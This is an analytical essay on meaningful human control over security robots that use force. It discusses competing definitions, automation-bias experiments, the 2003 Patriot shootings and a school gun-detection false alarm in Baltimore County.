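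Handing over less to the guard would help. The robot can keep driving, avoiding pillars and keeping the man in view, while the guard decides only about force. Until the guard confirms that he has taken over, the robot should keep its siren on and its spray locked, so that he and the software never both control it. If he doesn't confirm within a couple of seconds, the alert should go to a second person.

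Dividing the work among several people also creates handovers. Cooney and colleagues describe a trial emergency in which rescue teams mostly used two people for each robot, an operator and a commander who made the decisions, and had occasional problems with communication and collisions. The people sharing control of a spraying robot have to know in advance which of them can approve force and whether any of them can stop it. The police officer who runs into the car park also needs to be able to stop the spray without first finding out who is controlling the robot, so the robot should have a large stop button on its casing that disables only the spray. An attacker could press it too, but he would have to let go of the woman or the knife.

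## What makes human control meaningful?

A guard who has to approve every use of pepper gel may still have no real say in whom the robot sprays. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes an extreme case in which a person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. The person fires every shot but could be replaced by a wire from the bulb to the weapon.

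Many writers would say that the guard in the car park lacks meaningful human control if all he gets is a blurred picture, the words "possible knife" and a button marked "approve". The term roughly means control good enough to keep the use of force guided by human reasons and answerable to responsible people. Writers disagree about what it requires.

### Where the phrase came from

Amoroso and Tamburrini note that Adams used the phrase "meaningful human control" about robotic warfare as early as 2001, but it became popular through Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. In a 2013 paper on UK policy, the group argued that control over an attack requires adequate information, a positive human action to start it, and accountability for the result. Governments held their first UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Article 36 circulated a memorandum beforehand that left the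 phrase undefined to start a discussion, according to Duck of Minerva.

Competing definitions soon followed. Sharkey's group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), offered one at the 2014 talks, and Horowitz and Scharre proposed another the next year. Roff and Moyes (2016) developed Article 36's version in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Moyes had helped promote that version as the organization's managing partner.

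| Definition | What people must know | What people must do | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting the target, the mission and the weapon's effects | Start the attack by a positive action | Accountability for the outcome |
| ICRAC | Everything relevant about the target area, including changes since planning | Think about the target, with time to deliberate | A way to suspend or abort the attack quickly |
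| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough to ensure that the attack is lawful | Make an informed, conscious decision | A tested weapon and trained operators |
| Roff and Moyes | The aim, the technology and the context | Act in time and be able to intervene | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and accountability |

All four definitions exclude the person with the light bulb. They differ most on how much the operator has to know and whether it must be possible to call off an attack. Horowitz and Scharre think ICRAC asks for too much, because soldiers have lacked full knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and even a thrown rock can't be called back. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a useful definition has to fit weapons that militaries already use without controversy, such as a missile that a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft visible only on his instruments.

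That is a good objection to a rule for every weapon, but it is much weaker for the gel-spraying robot in the car park. Such robots have no long tradition to preserve, and this one is a few metres from its target and has a valve that can close halfway through a burst. It can be reasonable to impose a requirement on a machine that a company is still designing, even if the same requirement would be absurd for a catapult.

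Roff and Moyes add that people must control individual attacks, because the laws of war require those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions each time. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. They worry that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack" until one order covers many targets over a wide area. A building's owner could do the same by treating his decision to switch the robot on in January as a decision about everyone it sprays that year.

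### Tracking and tracing

None of these lists explains why its items add up to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and their account has become the leading philosophical one.

One account of meaningful human control starts with the conditions under which a person is responsible for an ordinary action. According to the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the process that led to the action must respond to reasons and be the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may see that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to do it, so his decision doesn't respond to the reasons he recognises. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. But someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and can't blame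 it for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act. They therefore extend the two conditions on a person to the whole system of people and machines, and call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing. Meaningful human control requires both.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make "responds" more precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that you watch the end of a Wimbledon final on television and conclude that Federer has won. He has, but rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which he also won. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, yet you didn't know he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. Applied to a knife detector, Nozick's test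 has two parts:

- If there were no knife, the detector would not report one.
- If there were a knife, the detector would report it.

Both statements are about what would happen in different circumstances, so a good score on past cases doesn't establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a robot trained on videos in which nearly all the attackers wore hoods could learn to identify attackers by their hoods. It might pass every test on similar videos and then spray a tenant who had put up his hood against the rain.

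Tracking requires the robot both to recognise the facts correctly and to change its behaviour when the reasons change. If the man drops the knife, the reason for spraying him disappears, and the robot must stop. A robot that correctly reports the dropped knife but keeps spraying doesn't track the reason.

A system can be under meaningful human control even when it ignores its operator, if it responds to the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others. The robot could therefore refuse a guard's order to spray a noisy teenager and still be under human control, because the law gives it a reason to refuse.

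Tracing requires someone involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do, what effects it might have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive.

The same person has to satisfy both parts of this condition. Suppose the robot's engineer knows that its camera confuses phones with knives in poor light, but thinks safe use is the owner's business. The owner accepts that he is responsible but believes the brochure's claim that the robot recognises weapons "day and night". Tracing fails because neither of them both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers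 and military commanders.

Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. Operators ought to check whether a system lets them do what they should, and designers ought to make that check reasonably easy. In the car park, the guard should find out before his first shift how long the video takes to reach him, and the manufacturer should give him a way to measure it. The purpose is to have somebody able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as somebody to blame afterwards.

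### Three versions of the car park robot

In the first version, a trained guard drives the robot by remote control. He has been watching the two people since they came in, with clear video and sound. If they start laughing, he leaves them alone, and if the man raises a knife, he sprays the gel. The robot tracks the guard's reasons because he works every control himself, and its actions trace back to him because he knows what the gel does and that he will have to answer for using it. This version normally passes both tests, but not always. If the microphone is broken, for example, he can't hear the laughter, and the robot may fail to track the most important fact.

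Now suppose the owner builds a small glass refuge with a lockable door at the edge of the car park. When somebody locks herself in and presses the panic button, a robot inside may spray anyone who breaks through the door after a loud warning. It stops if the person backs away. No guard is watching. A manager has tested the robot, knows how it fails, and has accepted responsibility for it in writing.

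This robot has far less to work out than one that patrols the open car park, but it still has to deal with a firefighter who breaks down the door with an axe to rescue the woman. If it would spray him, it doesn't track the relevant reasons, however narrow its limits are. The owner could fit an outside switch for fire crews, like those on many lifts, so that the robot wouldn't have to recognise them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count changing the surroundings as a way to improve control, and give the example of separate lanes that keep self-driving cars away from cyclists. If testing found no other serious exceptions, the refuge robot could be under meaningful human control with nobody in or on the loop.

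In the last version, a guard in the loop approves each use of force for 30 patrol robots. He has three seconds per alert and sees only a still picture with a red box around the suspected attacker. If the object were a phone, he would probably press "approve" anyway. The use of gel would then depend on the software's label rather than the facts, so tracking fails. Tracing may fail as well, since he can't tell when the red box is likely to be wrong. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2023 paper on automated driving, gives similar reasons why armies shouldn't settle for an operator somewhere in the "kill chain". Operators often have incomplete information and little time, and they tend to accept the system's recommendations.

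On this account, a person in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. The refuge robot might be under meaningful human control without anyone in the loop, while the overloaded guard is in the loop but lacks that control.

The claim that nobody has to be in the loop is more controversial. Asaro holds that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda, a writer on military targeting, argues that a commander can control an autonomous weapon by following NATO's planning procedures before launching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be exercised in advance, but doubt that existing procedures would ensure it. The commander would have to understand, among other things, how the weapon behaves in that particular place and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Requiring commanders to know this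 doesn't ensure that they do. As of 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that robots starting attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful human control, and the open car park is unstructured.

Their account also has the uncomfortable result that people can have meaningful control of a weapon they use wrongly. They say this of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, because the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. Likewise, an owner might set his robot to spray rough sleepers, and the robot might do it reliably. In their view, meaningful human control is necessary for acceptable force but not sufficient. Anyone who requires it of a protective robot should therefore also state whose reasons the robot has to track. When the robot uses force, it should track the conditions that justify defending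 someone, such as imminence and necessity, and not merely the owner's wishes.

### Three roles for a human

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) would be much less willing to accept the refuge robot. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they derive what meaningful control requires from three roles that humans must keep.

One role of human control is to guard against failure. Machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool it, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which hardly any human would do. So even if a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, a person might still catch some of its mistakes. In the car park, a guard might notice that the robot has mistaken a selfie stick for a knife.

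People must also be accountable. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge. A commander whose weapon behaves bizarrely can say she had neither, which may leave a responsibility gap. Amoroso and Tamburrini want humans to have enough control over the choice of target that a court could fairly convict someone of a crime.

The human's remaining role is to act as the moral agent, so that a person rather than a machine makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. This is meant to answer the objection that leaving such decisions to a machine violates dignity.

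The requirement that a human fill all three roles is important because a person can fill one without filling the others. The guard with 30 robots may be very useful for taking the blame, but he is a poor safeguard and hardly makes a moral decision about anyone. An owner who hired him mainly to have somebody to discipline would not satisfy the model.

How much control this takes depends on the weapon and its use. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch government's approach, which relies on commanders' decisions at the planning stage, because civilians may arrive after the launch. They also reject a ban on all autonomy, which would outlaw missile defences that few people object to. Whether a weapon can be an exception to their default, under which a human chooses the target, depends on three kinds of facts:

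- What the weapon does, including whether it is defensive and whether its targets are people or objects.
- Where it operates, and especially whether civilians are present.
- How it works. Searching an area for a long time, learning from data and operating in swarms all make behaviour harder to predict, so they count in favour of stricter control.

Missile interceptors can qualify as being under meaningful human control, but almost the only factor in the patrol robot's favour is that it is defensive. It aims at people, operates among bystanders, stays on standby all night and probably uses learned software.

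Amoroso and Tamburrini allow an exception for weapons that attack with no further human involvement only if the limits on space and time are so tight that a human has in effect chosen the target. A missile salvo against a particular line of tanks could meet that standard, because the person who fires it has already picked the tanks. The refuge robot probably couldn't, because its owner doesn't know who will come through the door.

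The two accounts therefore disagree about whether anyone has to consider the particular person who gets hurt. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) is closer to Amoroso and Tamburrini's account. It doesn't regard the unpredictability of self-learning weapons as a decisive objection, but it still argues for prohibiting weapons with a human out of the loop. It accepts some weapons with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions.

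The best reason to keep a person involved is to catch exceptions, such as a firefighter breaking down the door, because nobody can list them all in advance. But this works only if the person has time to notice the exception. If a guard's veto would come too late to spare the firefighter, the owner has to strengthen the door to gain time, leave the robot unarmed, or accept that it will act without a human check.

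The strict default is still sensible, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. In civilian life, a legislature or regulator could decide the exceptions, since there is no group of states to agree on them. The robot's owner shouldn't decide them, because he saves a guard's wages if less human control is required.

### Is the phrase too vague?

Almost everyone can support "meaningful human control" while the term remains undefined. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and lead to bad policy. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* finds that the term's meaning shifted even within Article 36's first paper, where at one point it came close to defining which weapons to prohibit. One of the term's early supporters later described it as a matter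 of processes and rules rather than physical control.

Roff and Moyes reply that diplomats worry too much about the word "meaningful", which only signals that governments still have to work out what form of control is necessary. Amoroso and Tamburrini see some value in the ambiguity, because it let countries with very different positions start talking. Governments at the UN talks agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but they agreed on little more.

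This is a fair defence of using the phrase to open negotiations, but it doesn't help someone buying a robot. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise "meaningful human control" under one definition while its robot falls far short of another. The buyer can get around the vagueness by asking what the guard sees, how long he has, what he can stop, and who has accepted responsibility for the result. The manufacturer's choice of definition matters little if the guard sees only a still picture, has three seconds to act, can't stop anything once the spray starts, and nobody has accepted responsibility.

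### Can anyone check that a robot tracks reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". That is hard to show because tracking depends on what the robot would do in situations that have never happened. If ten yes-or-no facts matter in the car park, such as whether the knife is real and whether the woman is the attacker, they can combine in 1,024 ways, not counting differences in the lighting, the camera angle or the people. With twenty such facts, there are more than a million combinations.

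Tracking doesn't have to be perfect. A system that works with probabilities can qualify, and people have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably it must respond. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* also treats tracking as a matter of degree. Testers can choose the cases that matter most and change one fact at a time, as Welsh does with his moral tests. Failing such a test is strong evidence that a robot isn't tracking the relevant reason, as when it sprays the man after he has dropped the knife. Passing is weaker evidence that it is, since the testers may not have thought of a case such as the firefighter.

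Neither a human guard nor a robot can be tested in every situation, but people have long experience of how other people misjudge things and much less experience of how a particular version of a robot's software does. That is a reason to demand more testing of the robot and to keep its limits narrow enough for the tests to cover most of the situations it will meet.

### When reasons don't settle what to do

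Researchers already disagreed about which reasons a system should respond to, an ambiguity that *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve. A newer criticism is that even if a system tracks the right reasons perfectly, those reasons might not determine what it should do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) reviews three proposals and finds this gap in each.

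Veluwenkamp proposes that systems should track good reasons, not simply whatever motivates the user. Kozlovski objects that a gambler may order his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has terrible reasons for going, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. Siebert and colleagues suggest setting moral limits in advance on what a system considers, so that the car could ignore the purpose of the trip but would drive across a lawn only in an emergency.

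Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. In their example, a driver, Lucy, wants to steer, so the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her immediate wish to steer conflicts with the more general aim of getting home safely.

Kozlovski argues that reasons sometimes leave several options open, and that none of these proposals deals with this. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may have good reasons for both, though neither is better and the two aren't exactly equal. Scoring every reason would produce a winner, but the scores would be falsely precise. The problem affects tracing too. If a system recommends one of two patients for an organ transplant and cites her age, the doctor still can't explain why her age outweighed the reasons for choosing the other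 patient.

This could happen in the car park when an unarmed man is gripping a woman's arm and shouting at her. Two sensible guards might disagree about whether to spray him or keep talking, and more information might not settle it. Kozlovski suggests that a system could detect such cases and refer them to a human. Designers could also choose one reasonable way of weighing the reasons and build it in.

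The problem is less serious for force than for careers or transplants, because force needs a justification and holding back usually doesn't. If the reasons for and against spraying the man don't settle the matter, the robot should keep talking, sound its siren and call the guard. Some cases remain hard, because holding back can leave a victim without help. A designer who has to choose how to weigh the two risks should write the choice down, so that the guard and the public know whose judgement the robot is applying.

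### Certifying the machine instead

Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the demand for meaningful human control is misguided. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons instead. In her view, the debate is about how to divide work between people and machines.

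Cummings starts from how badly people decide in combat. Drone crews are out of physical danger, but they still have biases and can't reliably absorb everything relevant in a short time. She says that putting them under time pressure with too much information is very far from meaningful human control. Some weapons already reliably hit fixed, mapped targets chosen in advance. Nobody controls these weapons in real time after launch, and she attributes their mistakes to people who gave them the wrong information. She calls meaningful human control an "illusory concept" and would aim instead for whatever division of work between humans and machines makes fewer mistakes than humans do.

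She is right that an overloaded guard's approval adds little besides delay. But this is an argument against treating any human in the loop as sufficient, a view that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also reject. Their account even requires something like certification, because nobody can understand what a robot will do unless it has been tested well. She disagrees more sharply with Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would still have a human decide even if a certified machine made fewer mistakes on average.

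Cummings's best examples are also unlike the car park. A bridge stays where it is after a planner chooses it as a target, but a man with a knife can drop the knife. Cummings conceded in 2019 that autonomous weapons were not ready for changing surroundings. Software has improved a great deal since then, but a certificate would still cover only the conditions the testers tried. The car park may be different next year, for instance if a nightclub opens next door.

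The robot and its guard should be certified together, with as many alerts and as few seconds per decision as the guard will have on a busy night. If the guard approves nearly everything under those conditions, including mistakes planted as a test, the pair should fail even though a human is in the loop. If the robot does better without the guard, it is still unclear who is responsible when it sprays someone by mistake.

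## Do human supervisors catch a machine's mistakes?

A guard who must approve each use of gel protects people only if he refuses when the robot has picked the wrong person and approves when it has picked the right one. Experiments and accident reports suggest that supervisors often do this badly. They accept the machine's answer too readily (automation bias), their attention fades when nothing happens for hours, and they are slow to take over a task they haven't been doing. Their performance depends heavily on how the machine's owner has set up the job.

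### Automation bias, inattention and slow takeover

Automation bias can lead the guard to approve spraying a man because the software has labelled his phone a knife, or to overlook a real attack because the robot hasn't raised an alert. Reviewing alerts doesn't help when the software misses an attack. When Omnilert's software missed the gun in the Nashville school shooting, no reviewer had a picture to check. A survivor has since sued the company, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.

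People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A guard who has rejected a hundred false alarms may reject the next alarm without checking it, even if someone needs help.

Monitoring for long periods makes both problems worse. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Watching a car park is less monotonous than this task, but a guard's shift is much longer than two hours.

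The best evidence on how quickly people take over from a machine comes from partly automated cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found that people react faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are holding a phone or looking at something else. A guard taking over from a robot also has to work out what two strangers are doing, which is harder than seeing that the car ahead has stopped.

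### Following a robot that has already failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at Georgia Tech in which a robot led volunteers one at a time to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main trial, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

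In small follow-up trials, the researchers tried other kinds of failure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, only a mistake during the emergency itself made people less willing to follow the robot. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers may have guessed that the fire wasn't real, or followed the robot to be polite or because they thought the experiment required it. Most were students, and nobody had asked them to supervise the robot. So the experiment is weak evidence of how often a trained guard would approve a mistake. It does give reason to doubt that people will become suspicious of a robot just because they have seen it fail at something else.

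### Wrong advice about whom to kill

The task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) was closer to the guard's job because participants had to make the decision themselves. In a simulated drone mission, each participant saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian and say how confident they were.

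A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer at random. The participant could change that answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their answer in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but their final answers after the robot disagreed were right only 54% of the time. In the second, 423 people online reversed 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Participants reversed as often when the robot was on a screen as when it was physically in the room, and making it more humanlike had only a small effect.

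Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants were initially only about 55% confident, and people who are unsure should listen to a competent adviser. Participants were also more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, and more likely to keep their answer when they had been confident in it. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was competent. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although they had seen no evidence of how well it performed.

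The guard can look at the video again, which gives him an advantage over these participants, who had to rely on memory. But he usually learns little about past alerts, since nobody follows up on the two people who walked off together. If the owner never tells him which alerts were right, he will have to guess how accurate the robot is, as the participants did.

### A larger test in nine countries

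*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Respondents had to tell whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that was labeled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm.

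Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, including rounds where the advice agreed with them. Random advice between two options disagrees with about half of all answers, so respondents may have switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them. The 23% figure is therefore not directly comparable with the much higher rates in the drone experiments.

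The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into a score. The estimated chance of people changing their answer on an AI's advice was 20% at the bottom of the scale, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. This suggests that a short introduction to AI, such as a half-day training course, could make a guard more trusting of it. But the differences are modest, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many other ways. Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake.

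Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the advice. Those with the least background got about half of the switches that mattered right, while those with the most got nearly 70% right. The share of correct switches is a more useful measure of supervision than how often people defer, because a guard who always ignored the robot would show no automation bias.

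*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the person alone was better than the AI. A guard is therefore most likely to help with the parts of the job he does better than the robot, such as recognising that two people are joking.

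### How many false alarms get past the reviewer?

In the earlier example, a detector raised about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones in a million encounters. If a guard reviews them all and rejects 95% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones, about 50 false alarms and 9 real ones remain. If he is tired and rejects only half of the false alarms, about 500 remain.

| Reviewer | False alarms left | Real attacks left | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
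| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Rejects 95% of false alarms and 5% of real ones | 50 | 9 | 16% |
| Rejects 95% of false alarms and 30% of real ones | 50 | 7 | 12% |
| Rejects 50% of false alarms and 5% of real ones | 500 | 9 | 2% |

Even the best reviewer in the table would let the robot spray more than five innocent people for every victim it helped. A reviewer would need a 99% rejection rate to make the two numbers roughly equal, which is hard to achieve with a few seconds and a poor picture.

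The row in which the guard rejects 30% of the real alarms is based on a laboratory result. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Only about 1 in 100 of the detector's alarms is real, so a guard who does well in a test where half of the alarms are real may do much worse at work.

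A second reviewer helps only if he forms his own opinion. If each of two guards independently rejected 95% of the false alarms, only two or three of the original 1,000 would get past both. But if the second guard sees that the first has already approved an alarm, he may just agree.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy Hornet on 2 April, killing its pilot.

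The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft didn't answer the unit's electronic identification signal, probably because of a fault in its own equipment. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats and done little to prepare them for false alarms. Much of the unit's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its course was changing.

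A human approved this shot, and the crew had a minute to decide, far longer than the guard in the car park will get. But they had almost nothing to check the label against. A guard who sees only the robot's cropped picture and the words "possible knife" would be in the same position. Footage of the previous minute from a second camera would help him more than a larger "approve" button.

In the Hornet's case, by contrast, the supervisor misunderstood what the machine would do next. The system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready without meaning to fire, but the unit was in automatic mode, so readying them caused it to fire.

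Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures, started by an error in an automated aid and made easier by the Army's habit of defaulting to automated settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot needed more operator oversight and control. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so the system could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With so many chances for error, even a very unlikely failure could be expected somewhere. These findings concern equipment and training from 2003 and don't show how today's Patriot would perform, but the same reasoning applies to patrol robots, which also have many chances for error.

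### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, the 16-year-old whose empty Doritos bag Omnilert's software flagged as a possible gun, was waiting for a ride with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends an alert for review.
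- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police handcuffed and searched the teenagers, many of the officers having drawn their guns, and found no weapon. (In CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, the cancellation appears to follow the search, but the official timeline puts it about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.)

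Omnilert's own monitoring team checked the image before the school system saw it and failed to catch the mistake. The company told The Baltimore Banner that the team thought the image showed a gun and forwarded it within seconds (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). Omnilert's spokesperson said the object would still look like a gun to most people, but Allen, who was shown the image by police, said it looked like a bag of chips.

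The school system's reviewers then correctly cancelled the alert within about two minutes. But it had already gone to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department, and the cancellation arrived as a separate text message that didn't retract the original. According to the state inspector general for education, whose report The Baltimore Banner quotes, the principal opened the link in the original alert, watched the video and enlarged the image, which could have caused her to overlook the second message. She noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

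In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the students allege that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on these claims. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, adds that the principal had received no training on Omnilert and had written that the object might not be a weapon. If so, her doubt was not passed on to the officers, who set out in response to a report of a person with a weapon.

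Human reviewers caught the machine's mistake, but the teenagers still ended up on their knees at gunpoint. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved. For the car park robot, rejecting an alert should lock the spray and replace the picture on everyone else's screen with the word "cancelled". The alert shouldn't reach anyone who can send armed people until a reviewer has approved it.

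The case also shows how rare real alarms can be. Since 2023, the county's software has sent staff thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The plaintiffs count this as more than 99% false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That figure may be slightly too high, because an alert about a realistic toy could be reasonable and still not require police. The reviewers must have stopped most of the false alarms, or armed officers would have been at the county's schools all the time. But they could spend a minute or two on each alert, which is far too long when a man is already raising a knife.

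### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

After the incident, the superintendent of Baltimore County's schools said the program had worked as intended by alerting humans so that they could look. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes her as adding that "humans have to verify". Omnilert likewise said the case showed why human review matters.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green's first objection is that most people can't do what the policies ask of them. They don't reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the result worse.

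He also objects that the rules can do harm even though nobody can satisfy them. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide by itself may accept it once a person has to approve the result. If that person can't catch the errors, the approval makes the algorithm seem safe without making it safer. The vendor and senior officials can also blame that person for the algorithm's mistakes.

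Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. Under this proposal, the car park's owner couldn't justify an unreliable detector by promising that a guard will check it. He would have to show how many false alarms the guard stops on an ordinary night.

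An imperfect detector with a good reviewer is arguably still a sensible design. Smoke alarms go off for burnt toast, and people look for a fire before they evacuate a hospital. Baltimore County's reviewers seem to have handled thousands of alerts without this sort of disaster. This is consistent with Green's argument, since he asks for evidence that reviewers catch the errors. He is right that merely requiring human approval doesn't provide that evidence.

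The argument is strongest where the machine uses force. If the owner says the guard makes the robot safe, but the guard approves nearly everything, it would have been better to leave out the gel. The owner might never have installed the gel without a guard to cite as a safety measure.

### What helps supervisors do better

Training seems to help when people experience the machine's mistakes. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic fault-finder. Those who saw it give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. In the evacuation experiment, having watched the robot get lost made no difference, which suggests that the practice has to resemble the real task. The guard should practise on alerts from his own robot in his own car park,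 including some in which the robot has wrongly picked out the victim.

Training also has to continue. Maryland's inspector general recommended training school executives and police twice a year, and could not confirm that the earlier sessions had taken place because nobody supplied attendance logs. Skills can fade when a machine does the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after doctors there began using AI to find growths. The doctors found growths in 28% of patients before and 22% after. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too, but the result is a good reason to have guards sometimes judge scenes without seeing the robot's label.

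Giving each guard fewer robots reduces the rush. In simulations of operators redirecting missiles in flight, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that performance dropped once people were busy for more than about 70% of the time. At the earlier rate of two one-minute alerts an hour from each robot, a guard reaches that level with 21 robots, so the owner should assign well under that number. But a guard with two robots may see nothing for days and stop watching. He needs other work that keeps him alert and he can drop at once.

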